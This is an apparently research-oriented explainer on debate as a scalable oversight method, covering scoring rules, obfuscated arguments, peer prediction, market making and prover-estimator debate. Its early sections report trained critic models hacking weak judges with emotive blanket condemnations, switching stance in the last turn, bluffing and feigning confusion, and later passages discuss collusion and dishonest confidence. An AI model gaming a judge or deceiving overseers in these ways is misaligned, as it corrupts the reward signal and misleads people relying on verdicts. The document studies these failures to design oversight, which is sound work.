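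Another version told Bob that if he found no error, he should name the part the judge should examine most closely, rather than call the solution correct. Bob did this in one of the published debates. Alice had solved the problem, and Bob named no mistake but asked the judge to look carefully at her calculus. She defended her derivation in a rebuttal, and the judge sided with her. Under a strict version of the flat rule, Bob would have won if the judge had been unable to follow the calculus.

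Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, saw similar behaviour with other models. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer of their two formats, the proposer could answer the first critique, but the critic had the last word.

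After the first 50 training steps in that format, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, for example as "not sufficient as a proof". A judge that can't tell a complete proof from an incomplete one has no good way to dismiss that complaint. The critic also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

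The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway, probably because the training compared each solution's reward with the average for eight solutions to the same problem. Suppose four solutions are right and four are wrong, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. If an accepted solution earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. Right solutions earn 0.075 more than that on average and wrong ones 0.075 less, so training favours right solutions even though the judge rejects four out of five of them.

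A harsh rule can therefore still work as a reward if it is harsher on false claims than on true ones. But under the flat rule, true and false claims both lose at an uncheckable leaf. A verdict from a judge like this one would also be of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular solution is right. Wells and colleagues treated the gain in accuracy as preliminary because they showed results from a single random seed and had put more work into the debaters' instructions than into those for the version without a critic.

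### Holding objections to the same standard

The judge could apply the burden to both sides by ruling against whoever last made a claim it can't check. In both the true proof and the interval argument, this gives the same verdict as letting an unrefuted claim stand. Bob's unspecific complaint loses in the true proof, as it should, but it also loses in the interval argument, where it is true but equally hard to check.

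The judge could instead let Bob challenge a claim without asserting anything, and require him to support an objection only if he states a fact of his own. In the code dispute, Alice would have to answer "show me that the library does this", while Bob would have to support "the library has an unreported bug". But since Bob doesn't have to support a bare challenge, he can repeat it at every level until Alice reaches a claim that the judge can't check.

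Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for a critic whose objection the proposer can show to be spurious. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and Bob, the critic, will lose if he says nothing. If he bluffs, he fools the judge 30% of the time, and Alice, the proposer, exposes him 40% of the time. Bluffing then gains Bob 0.6 points on average before any penalty. Since the penalty applies only when Alice exposes him, it must exceed 1.5 points to deter him. If the claim is uncheckable, Alice may never be able to expose the bluff, and then no penalty would deter him.

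A large penalty can also deter an honest critic from objecting. If a real objection succeeds 60% of the time but the judge mistakes it for a bluff 20% of the time, Bob does better by keeping quiet once the penalty exceeds six points.

If Bob had the burden of proof, he would also struggle to meet it when he is right. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with access to the true answers. He learned well when they rewarded him for accurately classifying Alice's solutions as correct or incorrect, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspected that the judge was too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind.

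Developers could also avoid training the critic to win. Gould, Martin, Aristizabal and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by sampling many responses and keeping the ones that did best. Improving only the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. If that result holds in real training, developers could use a critic that never learns to bluff. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training against a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic.

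### Ambiguous claims

The flat rule may be poorly suited to ambiguity, because Alice loses whenever the judge can't tell what she means. Barnes and colleagues found it very difficult to refer precisely to a concept within 250 characters of text, especially a concept new to the judge. Honest debaters face the same limit as dishonest ones, so the rule would punish both.

Debaters can also pretend to be confused. In an early debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density varied throughout the iceberg. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant, then asked its own question. Barnes and colleagues describe this as stalling. If a debater automatically lost for making an ambiguous claim, its opponent could win by pretending not to understand.

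Bob found a similar tactic in the DeepMind experiment. He complained that problems were ambiguous, for example because they didn't say whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The complaint rarely won most of the eight votes, but even two votes earned him 0.25.

OpenAI's team let debaters cross-examine saved copies of their opponents, to punish inconsistency instead of ambiguity. The questioner could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If Alice has a settled meaning for "displacement", she can explain it and continue. Otherwise, her copies may contradict her or one another.

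### Testing whether the author could know

In the interval argument, Alice pretends to know something that neither debater can work out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes exposing this pretence by giving the debaters a source that can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The source represents everything they can work out by their own methods, including shortcuts that a person couldn't follow. For each of the 128 intervals, the source would answer "I don't know", but Alice still claims that the interval contains no divisor.

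This allows a selective rule, under which the author loses only if the challenger shows that she was bluffing. Bob does this by planting a question, which means that he makes up a question similar to hers to which he already knows the answer:

1. Alice writes out her argument, including the answers she claims to know.
2. Bob either challenges one of those answers, as in an ordinary debate, or plants a question.
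3. If he plants one, a fresh copy of Alice that has not seen the debate has to respond to it.
4. If the copy gives an answer, Bob may move the debate to the planted question, where he can use what he knows to expose a wrong answer.
5. If the copy says "I don't know", Bob has to challenge one of Alice's original answers.

The test works only if Bob can produce such questions efficiently and the copy can't distinguish them from questions in real debates.

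Factoring meets both conditions. Bob multiplies two large random primes to get a new number, M. He then chooses an interval that contains the smaller prime and asks the copy whether any number in it divides M. If the copy answers "no", as Alice did 128 times, Bob names the prime and the judge confirms by division that it divides M. If the copy answers "yes", Bob can ask it to name the divisor, which it can't do. Bob never has to find the false claim in Alice's original argument.

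The test could also be used on code. Suppose Alice says her program works when two requests arrive in a rare order. Bob could write a similar program with a hidden fault of this kind and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether it works. But he would have to make the fault about as hard to find as a real one, and he may have no way of knowing how hard that is.

### Questions that Bob cannot plant

For some kinds of problem, nobody can produce a question and its answer together. The post's counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, a one-way function like bitcoin's that turns any text into a fixed-length string. Given a random text *x*, the task is to find a second text *w* that makes the hash of the two together meet a fixed target. Bitcoin-mining computers solve problems like this by trying one *w* after another. Finding even one matching pair of *x* and *w* is as hard for Bob as it is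 for Alice.

Planting a solution is easy if the task is changed slightly, to finding a *w* whose hash is *x*. Bob picks *w* at random, computes its hash and gives the result to Alice as *x*. To her, *x* looks like any other random string, but Bob knows the answer. He can choose the target to fit his solution, which he can't do in the mining problem because the target is fixed in advance.

The post also considers a more general way for Bob to produce a question with a known answer. He picks any possible solution and checks whether it meets the condition in the question. If it doesn't, he reverses the condition so that the solution meets it. Suppose the question is whether a network has a path of at most 20 steps between two points, with no point visited twice. If Bob's path has 30 steps, he asks instead whether there is one of more than 20 steps.

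But an honest Alice may be unable to answer Bob's reversed question, even though she can answer every question in her own argument. For example, computers can find the shortest path quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether a long enough path exists.

### Answering "I don't know"

A reader objected that Alice's copy could answer "I don't know". Even without seeing the debate, the copy would notice that it had no divisor of M, and it could behave differently from the Alice who wrote the argument. Under the fifth step above, Bob then has to choose among Alice's 128 claims, which is the difficulty the planted question was meant to avoid.

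The judge could count "I don't know" against Alice, but then Bob would benefit from planting questions that nobody could answer, and an honest author would lose. One of the researchers replied to the reader that repeated "I don't know" answers would count as evidence only if there were reason to think the planted questions were about as hard as the original ones. The team did not know how to state that requirement usefully, so it could not show that the protocol works. The researcher added that they had found a different protocol with better properties.

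For milder cases, the researcher suggested giving one debater more computing power and seeing whether the answer changes. If Alice stops at the best answer she could find in an hour, Bob may find a better one in ten hours. This would not help much with the interval argument, because Bob has nothing to show for the extra work unless he finds a divisor.

### The interval argument and the true proof

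The flat rule gives Alice −1 in both debates. This is correct for the interval argument, but it also penalizes her for the true proof, which has no errors. If the two kinds of debate are equally common, the rule is off by one point on average, the same as calling a tie or letting an unrefuted claim stand.

This rule gives Alice a stronger incentive than a tie would to find an argument the judge can check, because finding one gains her two points instead of one. But where no such argument exists, she loses whether she tells the truth or lies. If the debaters can choose who makes the claims, each will want the other to go first, and an expert with a correct but uncheckable answer does best to keep it to herself.

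The selective rule could separate the two debates. In the table, Alice's argument stands if she passes the test or if Bob has to return to her original claims.

| Rule | Interval argument | True proof |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rule | −1 | −1 |
| Same burden on objections | +1 | +1 |
| Planted question, and the copy tries to answer | −1 | +1 |
| Planted question, and the copy says "I don't know" | +1 | +1 |
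| The same, but "I don't know" loses | −1 | −1 |
| Correct verdict | −1 | +1 |

Only the third row matches the correct verdicts. It requires the copy in the interval argument to bluff when it could safely admit ignorance. It also requires Bob to plant a step in the true proof that Alice's copy can judge, and her copy to judge it correctly.

Passing the test shows that Alice can answer questions of a certain kind, but she may still have lied about the ones in her argument. If she can read the library's source code and the judge can't, her copy will pass any fair test about the library. She can then misreport what one function does, and Bob still has no evidence to show the judge.

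## Scoring stated probabilities

Under the sixth rule, each debater gives a probability for the final claim, such as a 98% chance that Alice's code works when two requests arrive in a rare order. A formula scores both probabilities once somebody learns whether the claim is true.

The scoring formula affects whether debaters state their confidence honestly. In an example from Barnes and Christiano, a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever answer looks better once the truth is known, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Training for wins would therefore teach both debaters to overstate their confidence in likely claims.

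### The logarithmic score

Barnes and Christiano's solution was a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best expected score by stating their real beliefs. A common example is the logarithmic score. A debater who gives a claim probability *q* scores ln *q* if the claim is true and ln(1 − *q*) if it is false. Scores are measured in nats and are never above zero.

| Outcome | Honest debater (98%) | Dishonest debater (99.99%) | Honest lead |
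|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true (98% of the time) | −0.020 | −0.0001 | −0.020 |
| Claim false (2% of the time) | −3.91 | −9.21 | +5.30 |
| Average | −0.098 | −0.184 | +0.086 |

The dishonest debater still scores slightly better almost every time, but loses so much in the rare failure that the honest debater gains about 0.086 nats per claim on average. Each debater's reward can be their own score minus the opponent's, so that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Alice can't change Bob's score by stating a different probability, so subtracting it doesn't change her best answer.

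Debaters must also learn to maximise their expected score rather than their win rate. If the reward depended only on who had the higher total score, the dishonest debater would still win 82% of debates with ten independent claims of this kind. The honest debater would win more than half of debates only if each had at least 35 such claims.

Limiting the penalty for rare failures can cause the same problem. If developers capped the loss on any claim at 5 nats to keep training stable, the honest debater's lead would shrink from 0.086 to 0.002. With a cap of 4.5 nats, the dishonest debater would score better. A squared-error score is also proper and needs no cap, but it gives the honest debater a lead of only about 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

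### Claims that depend on one another

Probabilities given separately for each claim can mislead when the claims are linked. After two rounds of Barnes and Christiano's construction in formal logic, Alice has four claims, exactly one of which is false, and Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Multiplying these probabilities as if the claims were independent gives her whole argument a 32% chance of being right, but the real chance is zero because one claim must be false.

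Barnes and Christiano therefore required both debaters to assess each of Alice's claims assuming that her earlier claims are true. Bob's four answers become 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%, which correctly multiply to zero. Alice can no longer accept all of Bob's figures and still defend her conclusion, because she needs all four claims to hold.

One way to score such answers is to count each one only if the claims it assumes are true. Bob's total is then ln(1/4), or −1.39 nats, whichever claim is false. If he had said 75% every time, without conditioning, his total would have been −2.25.

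Bob can use conditioning even when he doesn't know how the claims are linked. If he is 95% sure that Alice's conclusion is false, and the conclusion follows from her claims, his conditioned answers should multiply to no more than 5%. He can spread his doubt over the claims in whatever way seems most likely to him, but he still can't show the judge that his figures are right.

### Using the judge's belief as the outcome

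A proper score needs an outcome, and nobody has one at an uncheckable leaf. The obvious substitute is the judge's own probability for the claim, *j*. A debater who reports *q* is then scored as if the claim were true with probability *j*:

S(*q*) = *j* ln *q* + (1 − *j*) ln(1 − *q*)

S′(*q*) = *j*/*q* − (1 − *j*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *j*.

So the debater scores best by reporting the judge's belief, whatever the debater believes. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) derives the general result for scoring one forecaster against another. A forecaster who doesn't know what the other will say does best by reporting the average of what the other might say.

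This can penalize an honest expert. Suppose Bob has read the library's source code and is 99% sure that a function is broken, while the judge is 90% sure that it works. Bob scores −4.15 if he reports a 1% chance that it works, but −0.33 if he reports the judge's 90%.

Bob could also try to change the judge's mind. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a forecaster gains by making the other party more certain, because confident agreement scores better than uncertain agreement. The best possible score is −0.69 if *j* is 50% and −0.20 if *j* is 95%. Subtracting the opponent's score cancels this shared gain. Each debater then benefits from moving the judge towards their own figure, much as they do when the judge's confidence sets the reward directly.

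### Checking a few claims, or waiting

Developers could pay to settle a small random sample of leaves. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 schemes, Lehmann (2024) notes that under a proper score, stating one's real belief gives the best expected score even if there is only a small chance that somebody will check the claim. For example, one could ask researchers how likely each of ten studies is to replicate, even if only one replication will take place.

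The incentive to be honest shrinks with the chance of a check. If developers settle one leaf in 1,000, the average advantage of honesty falls from 0.086 nats to 0.000086. They can multiply the scores by 1,000 to restore the average, but the rewards then become much noisier. Lehmann also notes that the guarantee assumes people care only about their average reward, so a forecaster who dislikes risk may report a probability other than the one they believe.

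The debaters must also be unable to predict which leaves will go unchecked. If they can recognise claims that no amount of checking could settle, they can lie about those and be honest about everything else. In the code dispute, a specialist could read the library's source code in a day, but might never settle what happens when two requests arrive in a rare order.

Waiting for later evidence has a similar weakness. If a company deploys Alice's program, crash reports may show who was right. If it rejects the program because of the debate, there will be no crash reports. Lehmann describes the same difficulty with policy advice, where nobody observes the effects of the decision not taken. For distant outcomes, the evidence may also arrive long after training has finished.

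Some outcomes also make the reward worthless. Lehmann gives the example of an adviser who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt. The firm can pay the adviser only if it survives, so the adviser does best to report no risk.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

One could also score the debaters against people who know more than the judge. Lehmann reviews a 2021 study by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts. The researchers told one group that they would earn most by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. This group was more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes.

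Lehmann suspects that the participants thought the superforecasters were much closer to the truth than they were, which gave them a reason to report their best guess. But trained debaters may know more than any panel, and a debater does better by leaving out knowledge the panel lacks, like someone who recognises an Iberian lynx but labels the picture "lynx" because others will.

Srinivasan and colleagues try to combine ordinary forecasters into a better-informed one. In their self-resolving market, people give probabilities one after another, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The organisers pay most participants according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one, and pay the last few a flat fee.

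The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so the final forecast stands in for the truth. A participant can do little to influence it by lying if enough people with independent information forecast later. Honest reporting is then the best strategy when everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and receive separate pieces of evidence, each with at least some minimum amount of information. Two copies of one AI model would hardly meet the separate-evidence condition, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues had not yet tested the design in practice.

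Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict what other people say, and it doesn't require anyone to be better informed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one participant is to give a particular answer, then estimates this again after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the rise in the logarithm of the estimated probability. If the estimate goes from 30% to 60%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

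Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and the training used no correct answers. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

These results suggest that a weak model can help train a stronger one, but the method needs other participants who are honest or at least independent. The main theorem assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs. A second theorem allows different beliefs if there are many varied participants and experts. Both theorems cover a model that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues largely leave collusion to future research. If the same obfuscated argument fools every participant, their wrong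 answers will predict one another well.

People can learn to collude quickly. In a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams, which Lehmann reviews, players of a simple peer-prediction game soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth. Players on fixed pay were more honest. Collusion was unusually easy in this game and honesty took no effort, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks.

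Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain why this problem is hard to remove. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. Students can read each essay carefully, or they can all glance at its length and grammar, which takes less work and still produces matching grades. A scheme based only on the grades can't distinguish the two approaches. Two debaters could likewise agree on whatever looks plausible at first sight.

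Gao and colleagues compared peer prediction backed by occasional checks with a simpler scheme, in which a teacher checks a random sample of the grades students give and students get a flat reward for the rest. The simpler scheme never needed more checks than any of the widely applicable peer-prediction schemes they examined, and it made honesty the best choice whatever other students did. If careful grading takes a student 1 point of effort and raises the average reward for a checked grade by 10 points, the teacher has to check just over one grade in ten.

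*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) turns this comparison into a scale. A peer-prediction scheme scores 1 if it works as well as checking every task and 0 if it does no better than paying people at random. The scale would let developers compare the cost of a panel with the cost of settling more leaves.

### Market making

*AI safety via market making*, a proposal from 2020, has one model, the market maker, predict what a person will think about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the trader, offers an argument meant to change that prediction as much as possible. The market maker then predicts again, and the two models repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The developers then discard the trader and use the market maker to answer questions.

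If the prediction is stable, no argument the trader can find would change it much. A false argument that raises the prediction earns the trader little in the long run if a rebuttal would lower it again, because the market maker learns to expect the rebuttal. But the method assumes that a person who hears enough arguments will end up believing the truth, and the proposal acknowledges that false arguments might persuade people better than true ones.

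It also needs both models to be myopic, meaning each maximizes only its reward for the current step. A trader that planned ahead could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each one.

A reader objected that the person in market making has to reach the right answer, whereas a debate judge only has to decide between two sides. Suppose the task is to add a million numbers, and each argument can cover only two of them. A debate can finish in about twenty rounds, as in the prime-counting example, but the person in market making would need about a million arguments. The proposal's author replied that the trader could cite the market maker's predictions for each half of the list.

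The reader answered that the person would then have to trust unchecked predictions, and that wrong predictions could support one another. For example, the trader could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that 2 + 5 is 8, and defend that prediction by citing the first answer. For a long calculation, the person might be able to confirm each rearrangement but not check either total.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version using existing language models without further training. The same model played both roles, and no person took part. It made as many as ten judgements, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the first and last. On five sets of questions, average gains for the Qwen models ranged from about 6 to 10 percentage points. The GPT and Llama families gained less and lost about a point on one set. OpenAI's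 two gpt-oss models became less accurate in eight of their ten tests.

Some of the gain may have come from letting the model reconsider rather than from the trader's arguments, because comparing the result with the model's first answer can't separate the two effects. The researchers also assumed that both roles would act in good faith and used questions with known answers. They treated the market as settled once the last three predictions were within 0.2 of one another, which is far too coarse to distinguish 98% from 99.99%.

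When the judge cannot check the final claim, market making has the same problem as scoring against the judge's belief. If no argument would help the judge settle the claim, a perfect market maker still reports what the judge will believe.

### The interval argument and the true proof

Suppose Alice gives every claim in both debates a 99.99% chance of being true, and Bob gives every claim 127/128, or about 99.2%. The table shows Alice's average score minus Bob's, in nats per leaf.

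| What the score uses | Interval argument | True proof |
|---|---|---|
| The truth about every leaf | −0.026 | +0.008 |
| The truth about one leaf in 1,000 | −0.000026 | +0.000008 |
| The judge's belief, if it is 127/128 | −0.026 | −0.026 |
| The judge's belief, if it is 100% | +0.008 | +0.008 |

If somebody eventually settles the leaves, the right debater scores higher both times. Bob's lead in the interval argument depends on the one leaf in 128 that is false, where Alice scores 4.36 nats lower than he does, while on every other leaf she scores 0.008 nats higher. Because of this variation, developers would need to settle about 850 leaves before Bob's average lead was twice its standard error. They would also need a divisor of N to settle the false leaf.

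Alice could avoid the loss by also saying 127/128. This is an honest probability for each interval taken alone, so she would tie with Bob even though N is not prime. Conditioning each claim on the earlier ones prevents this. If the first 127 intervals contain no divisor, the last one must contain it, so the honest probability for the last claim is 0%. If Alice says 99.99% throughout, she loses to Bob by about 4.4 nats over the whole argument.

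Conditioning also holds Bob to his overall estimate in the true proof. If he says there is a 50% chance of an error somewhere, his answers for the 128 steps have to multiply to 50%. Once somebody confirms all the steps, he loses to Alice by about 0.68 nats.

If nobody settles the leaves, no score can distinguish the two debates. The debaters state the same probabilities in both, and the judge has the same belief about each leaf, so any formula based on these numbers gives the same result. A panel could distinguish them only if its members knew something about the proof or the intervals that the judge doesn't, and the developers would again be relying on an outside source.

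## Making the author find the error in an opponent's probabilities

Bob loses the interval argument under several of the earlier rules because he can't say which claim is false. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in June 2025, he only has to give a probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then has to pick a claim on which his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, Alice can't do this and earns almost nothing. This reverses the default under which an unrefuted claim stands.

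In this protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob is like a bookmaker, who doesn't have to know which horse will win as long as his customers can't beat the odds he sets.

### One debate, round by round

Suppose Alice claims that her change to the code works. The debate goes as follows:

1. Bob states a probability that the claim is true. A random draw comes out "true" with that probability, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw agrees with her claim.
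2. Alice says 1 if she thinks Bob's probability is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if it seems about right.
3. She splits the claim into smaller ones and gives a rule for combining them, such as "the change works if at least two of these three claims are true".
4. Bob gives a probability for each smaller claim in turn, conditioned on the answers drawn for the earlier ones. A random draw turns each probability into "true" or "false" before he moves to the next claim.
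5. The combining rule turns these answers into a result for the larger claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. Subtract Bob's earlier probability from this result, then multiply by Alice's 1, 0 or −1 and by the weight of the round. That is Alice's reward for the round.
6. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2 with that claim and Bob's probability for it.
7. In the last round, a person (the human-judgement oracle) judges the claim, and the person's answer replaces the drawn result in the formula.

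Bob receives the negative of Alice's total. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate provides any material the person needs in the last round, so she can't tailor it to the route the debate took.

The rounds count down from *d* to 0. Round *k* has weight *r*^*k*, and the opening reward is *r*^(*d* + 1). The reward ratio *r* is ε(1 − ρ)/4, where ε is the size of the error in Bob's probabilities that Alice's argument must tolerate, and ρ limits how much of that error may reach her conclusion. This ρ is a fraction below 1, unlike the fragility number for which Li and colleagues use the same letter. If ε is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, *r* is 0.1 × 0.5/4, or 1/80, so each round counts 80 times as much as the one before. With a single split, the opening reward is 1/6,400, the middle round has weight 1/80 and the last round has weight 1.

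Suppose Alice's three smaller claims are all true and she knows it, but Bob opens with only 60% for the change. She says 1 in both rounds. Her average reward depends on what Bob says next:

| Bob's probability for each smaller claim | Chance that at least two come out true | Alice's reward, middle round | Alice's reward, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 90% | 97% | 0.0047 | 0.10 |
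| 57% | 60% | about 0 | 0.43 |

In the first row, Bob contradicts his own opening estimate. In the last row, he stays consistent with it but contradicts the person, and he loses far more. If he had said 100% from the start, Alice would have received only the opening reward of 1/6,400, or about 0.00016. Even Bob's smallest possible loss after lying is about 30 times that.

The weights grow so that catching Bob in an error late in the debate makes up for anything Alice lost earlier. With these numbers, an error of 0.1 in his last probability earns her 0.1, eight times the most she can lose in the middle round.

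### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose the depth of the debate so that the opening reward is 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the question in bits. *V* is Alice's total reward, and E[*V*] is its average. Their main theorem has two parts.

Completeness means that honesty pays. If Alice has a suitable argument for the truth, she has a strategy with

E[*V*] ≥ (1 − ε)/*n*

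against every Bob, however much computing power he has.

Soundness means that lying doesn't. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that takes only moderately more computing than hers and gives

E[*V*] ≤ P(Alice's answer is correct)/*n* + η

on average over the questions. Bob can make the margin η smaller by computing more.

If Alice answers a share *w* of the questions wrongly, Bob can limit her reward to (1 − *w*)/*n* + η, while honesty would earn her at least (1 − ε)/*n*. Lying can therefore benefit her only if *w* is at most ε + *n*η. After allowing for imperfect training and a few questions without a suitable argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that Alice is right on more than 1 − 4ε of the questions. With ε = 0.1, this lower bound is only 60%. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the bound to 96%, but it also reduces *r* to 1/800 and the opening reward in a debate with one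 split to 1/640,000.

This conclusion applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then gives his best reply. Developers would approximate this by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

The reward for honesty is small, so developers need roughly *n* debates to detect it. That is still far fewer than they would need if Bob challenged claims at random. If the full argument has *n*² steps and *n* is 6,400, a random challenge finds a single error about once in 41 million debates.

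### Probabilities that Alice cannot beat

Soundness depends on Bob finding good probabilities for claims he can't check. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into *q* smaller claims, exactly one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his probability differs from the truth by only 1/*q*. If she hides the error in the same way again, the gap shrinks to 1/*q*². With ten claims per split, the gap is ten percentage points after one round and one point after two.

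Alice can't gain even this small amount on average. If she says that Bob's probability is too low, she gains 1/*q* when the claim is true and loses (*q* − 1)/*q* when it is false. True claims are *q* − 1 times as common as false ones, so the gains and losses cancel.

For less tidy arguments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. They start him with equal probabilities for every combination of answers, then look for a test based on Alice's strategy that distinguishes his probabilities from the correct answers. Each time they find one, they adjust his probabilities to defeat it. This is online gradient descent, a standard method of making small corrections in response to a series of changing objections, and it stops after a limited number of corrections. Bob's final strategy only needs to contain those corrections, so it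 needs little more computing than Alice's.

But nobody can run the procedure, because every correction uses the correct answers. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, notes that the proof relies on an exponential-time algorithm and says this is probably unavoidable. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

Bob's strategy may also be large. Its size grows with 2^(2*q*), because it has to represent every combination of answers to *q* claims. That factor is 16 for two claims and about a million for ten. The theorem treats *q* as a constant, but that constant can grow roughly as *c*(8/ε)^*c* for an argument of *n*^*c* steps. For ε = 0.1 and *c* = 2, ignoring constant factors, *q* is 12,800, and 2^(2*q*) has more than 7,000 digits. This is an upper bound from the proof, and simple cases need much less. With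 one hidden error, Bob only has to divide 1 by *q*.

Bob must also know whatever Alice knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same methods of reasoning, as when they are copies of one model. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning, Irving thinks she shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from him. But a much stronger Alice could choose a path through her argument that Bob can't defend against.

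### Arguments that survive small errors

Completeness requires a stable argument. In the original theorem, an argument is stable if an error of less than ε in each smaller claim's probability changes the conclusion's probability by less than ρε. For ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, errors of less than ten percentage points in the smaller claims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by less than five points in a stable argument.

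An argument that needs two claims to be true fails this test. Lowering both from 100% to 90% lowers the conclusion to 81%, a shift of 19 points, or nearly 2ε. Even when one claim alone decides the conclusion, lowering it to 90% shifts the conclusion by 10 points. But if any two of three claims are enough, lowering all three to 90% shifts the conclusion by only 2.8 points.

Repeated splits make the difference larger. If every claim needs both of its supporting claims, a ten-point error grows to 19 points one level up and 34 points at the next. If every claim needs only two of its three supporting claims, the error shrinks to 2.8 points and then to 0.2.

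The true proof needs all 128 steps. If Bob lowers the probability of each step from 100% to 99%, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 28%, but Alice can point to an error of only one percentage point in any single step. In a comment on the post, Barnes pointed out that the definition rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step.

Another reader suggested a non-mathematical example, whether the largest human is male. If a random man is even slightly more likely than not to be larger than a random woman, the largest of several billion people is probably a man, and if he is slightly less likely, it is probably a woman. The answer changes abruptly as the estimated probability passes 50%.

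Brown-Cohen and Irving emphasise that the protocol is safe without stability but needs it to be useful. If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can still prevent her from being rewarded for a lie, but she may get no reward for honesty either.

They also require that Alice know the answer to every claim she makes. Irving noted that without this condition, Alice could rewrite her question as a huge algebraic problem with many redundant checks. Her argument would look stable, but nobody could answer the claims in it.

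UK AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, Alice may have to interpret the question before she can offer several pieces of evidence, and a wrong interpretation invalidates them all. The theorems assume that everyone, including Bob, knows the correct answer at such points, which is unrealistic for arguments in ordinary language.

A revised proof replaces the strict limit with a bound based on fractional block sensitivity, the fragility number that Li and colleagues later used in their own protocol. If Bob gives each claim a small chance *e* of being wrong, he can raise the conclusion's chance of being wrong to at most *e* times this number. The revised proof sets 1/*r* equal to the fragility number, and an honest Alice's guaranteed reward is again the opening reward, *r*^(*d* + 1).

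Under the revised proof, Alice can earn something for the true proof if a person can check its steps. If she halves it seven times, each split produces two claims that must both be true, so the fragility number is 2 and her guaranteed reward is 1/2^8, or 1/256. If she lists all 128 steps at once, the fragility number is 128 and the guaranteed reward is 1/128², or 1/16,384.

### Independent evidence

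A claim that fails the stability test may pass if Alice supports it in several independent ways. In the code dispute, she might offer the library's documentation, a run of the program and a reading of the library's source code. The claim would then stand if at least two of the three supported it. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Scientists who combine many studies run a similar test by dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

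Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if every human judgement in the argument has enough independent support. In the basic version, each piece of evidence must be right with probability at least 1 − ε/(4*n*), whatever the other pieces show. For ε = 0.1 and *n* = 6,400, each piece can be wrong at most about four times in a million. Less reliable pieces, even those right with probability two thirds, are enough if there are more of them, but the number needed for each claim also grows exponentially with the depth of the debate.

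The judge can't confirm independence by checking pieces of evidence one at a time. Suppose the documentation is wrong, a tutorial repeats the mistake, and someone writes the test from the tutorial. Alice appears to have three pieces of evidence, but all three are wrong because of the same mistake.

A 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, calculates how much correlated errors matter. If each piece of evidence is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of 11 independent pieces is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all 11 share one blind spot, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Each piece still has the expected error rate, so the judge sees nothing unusual.

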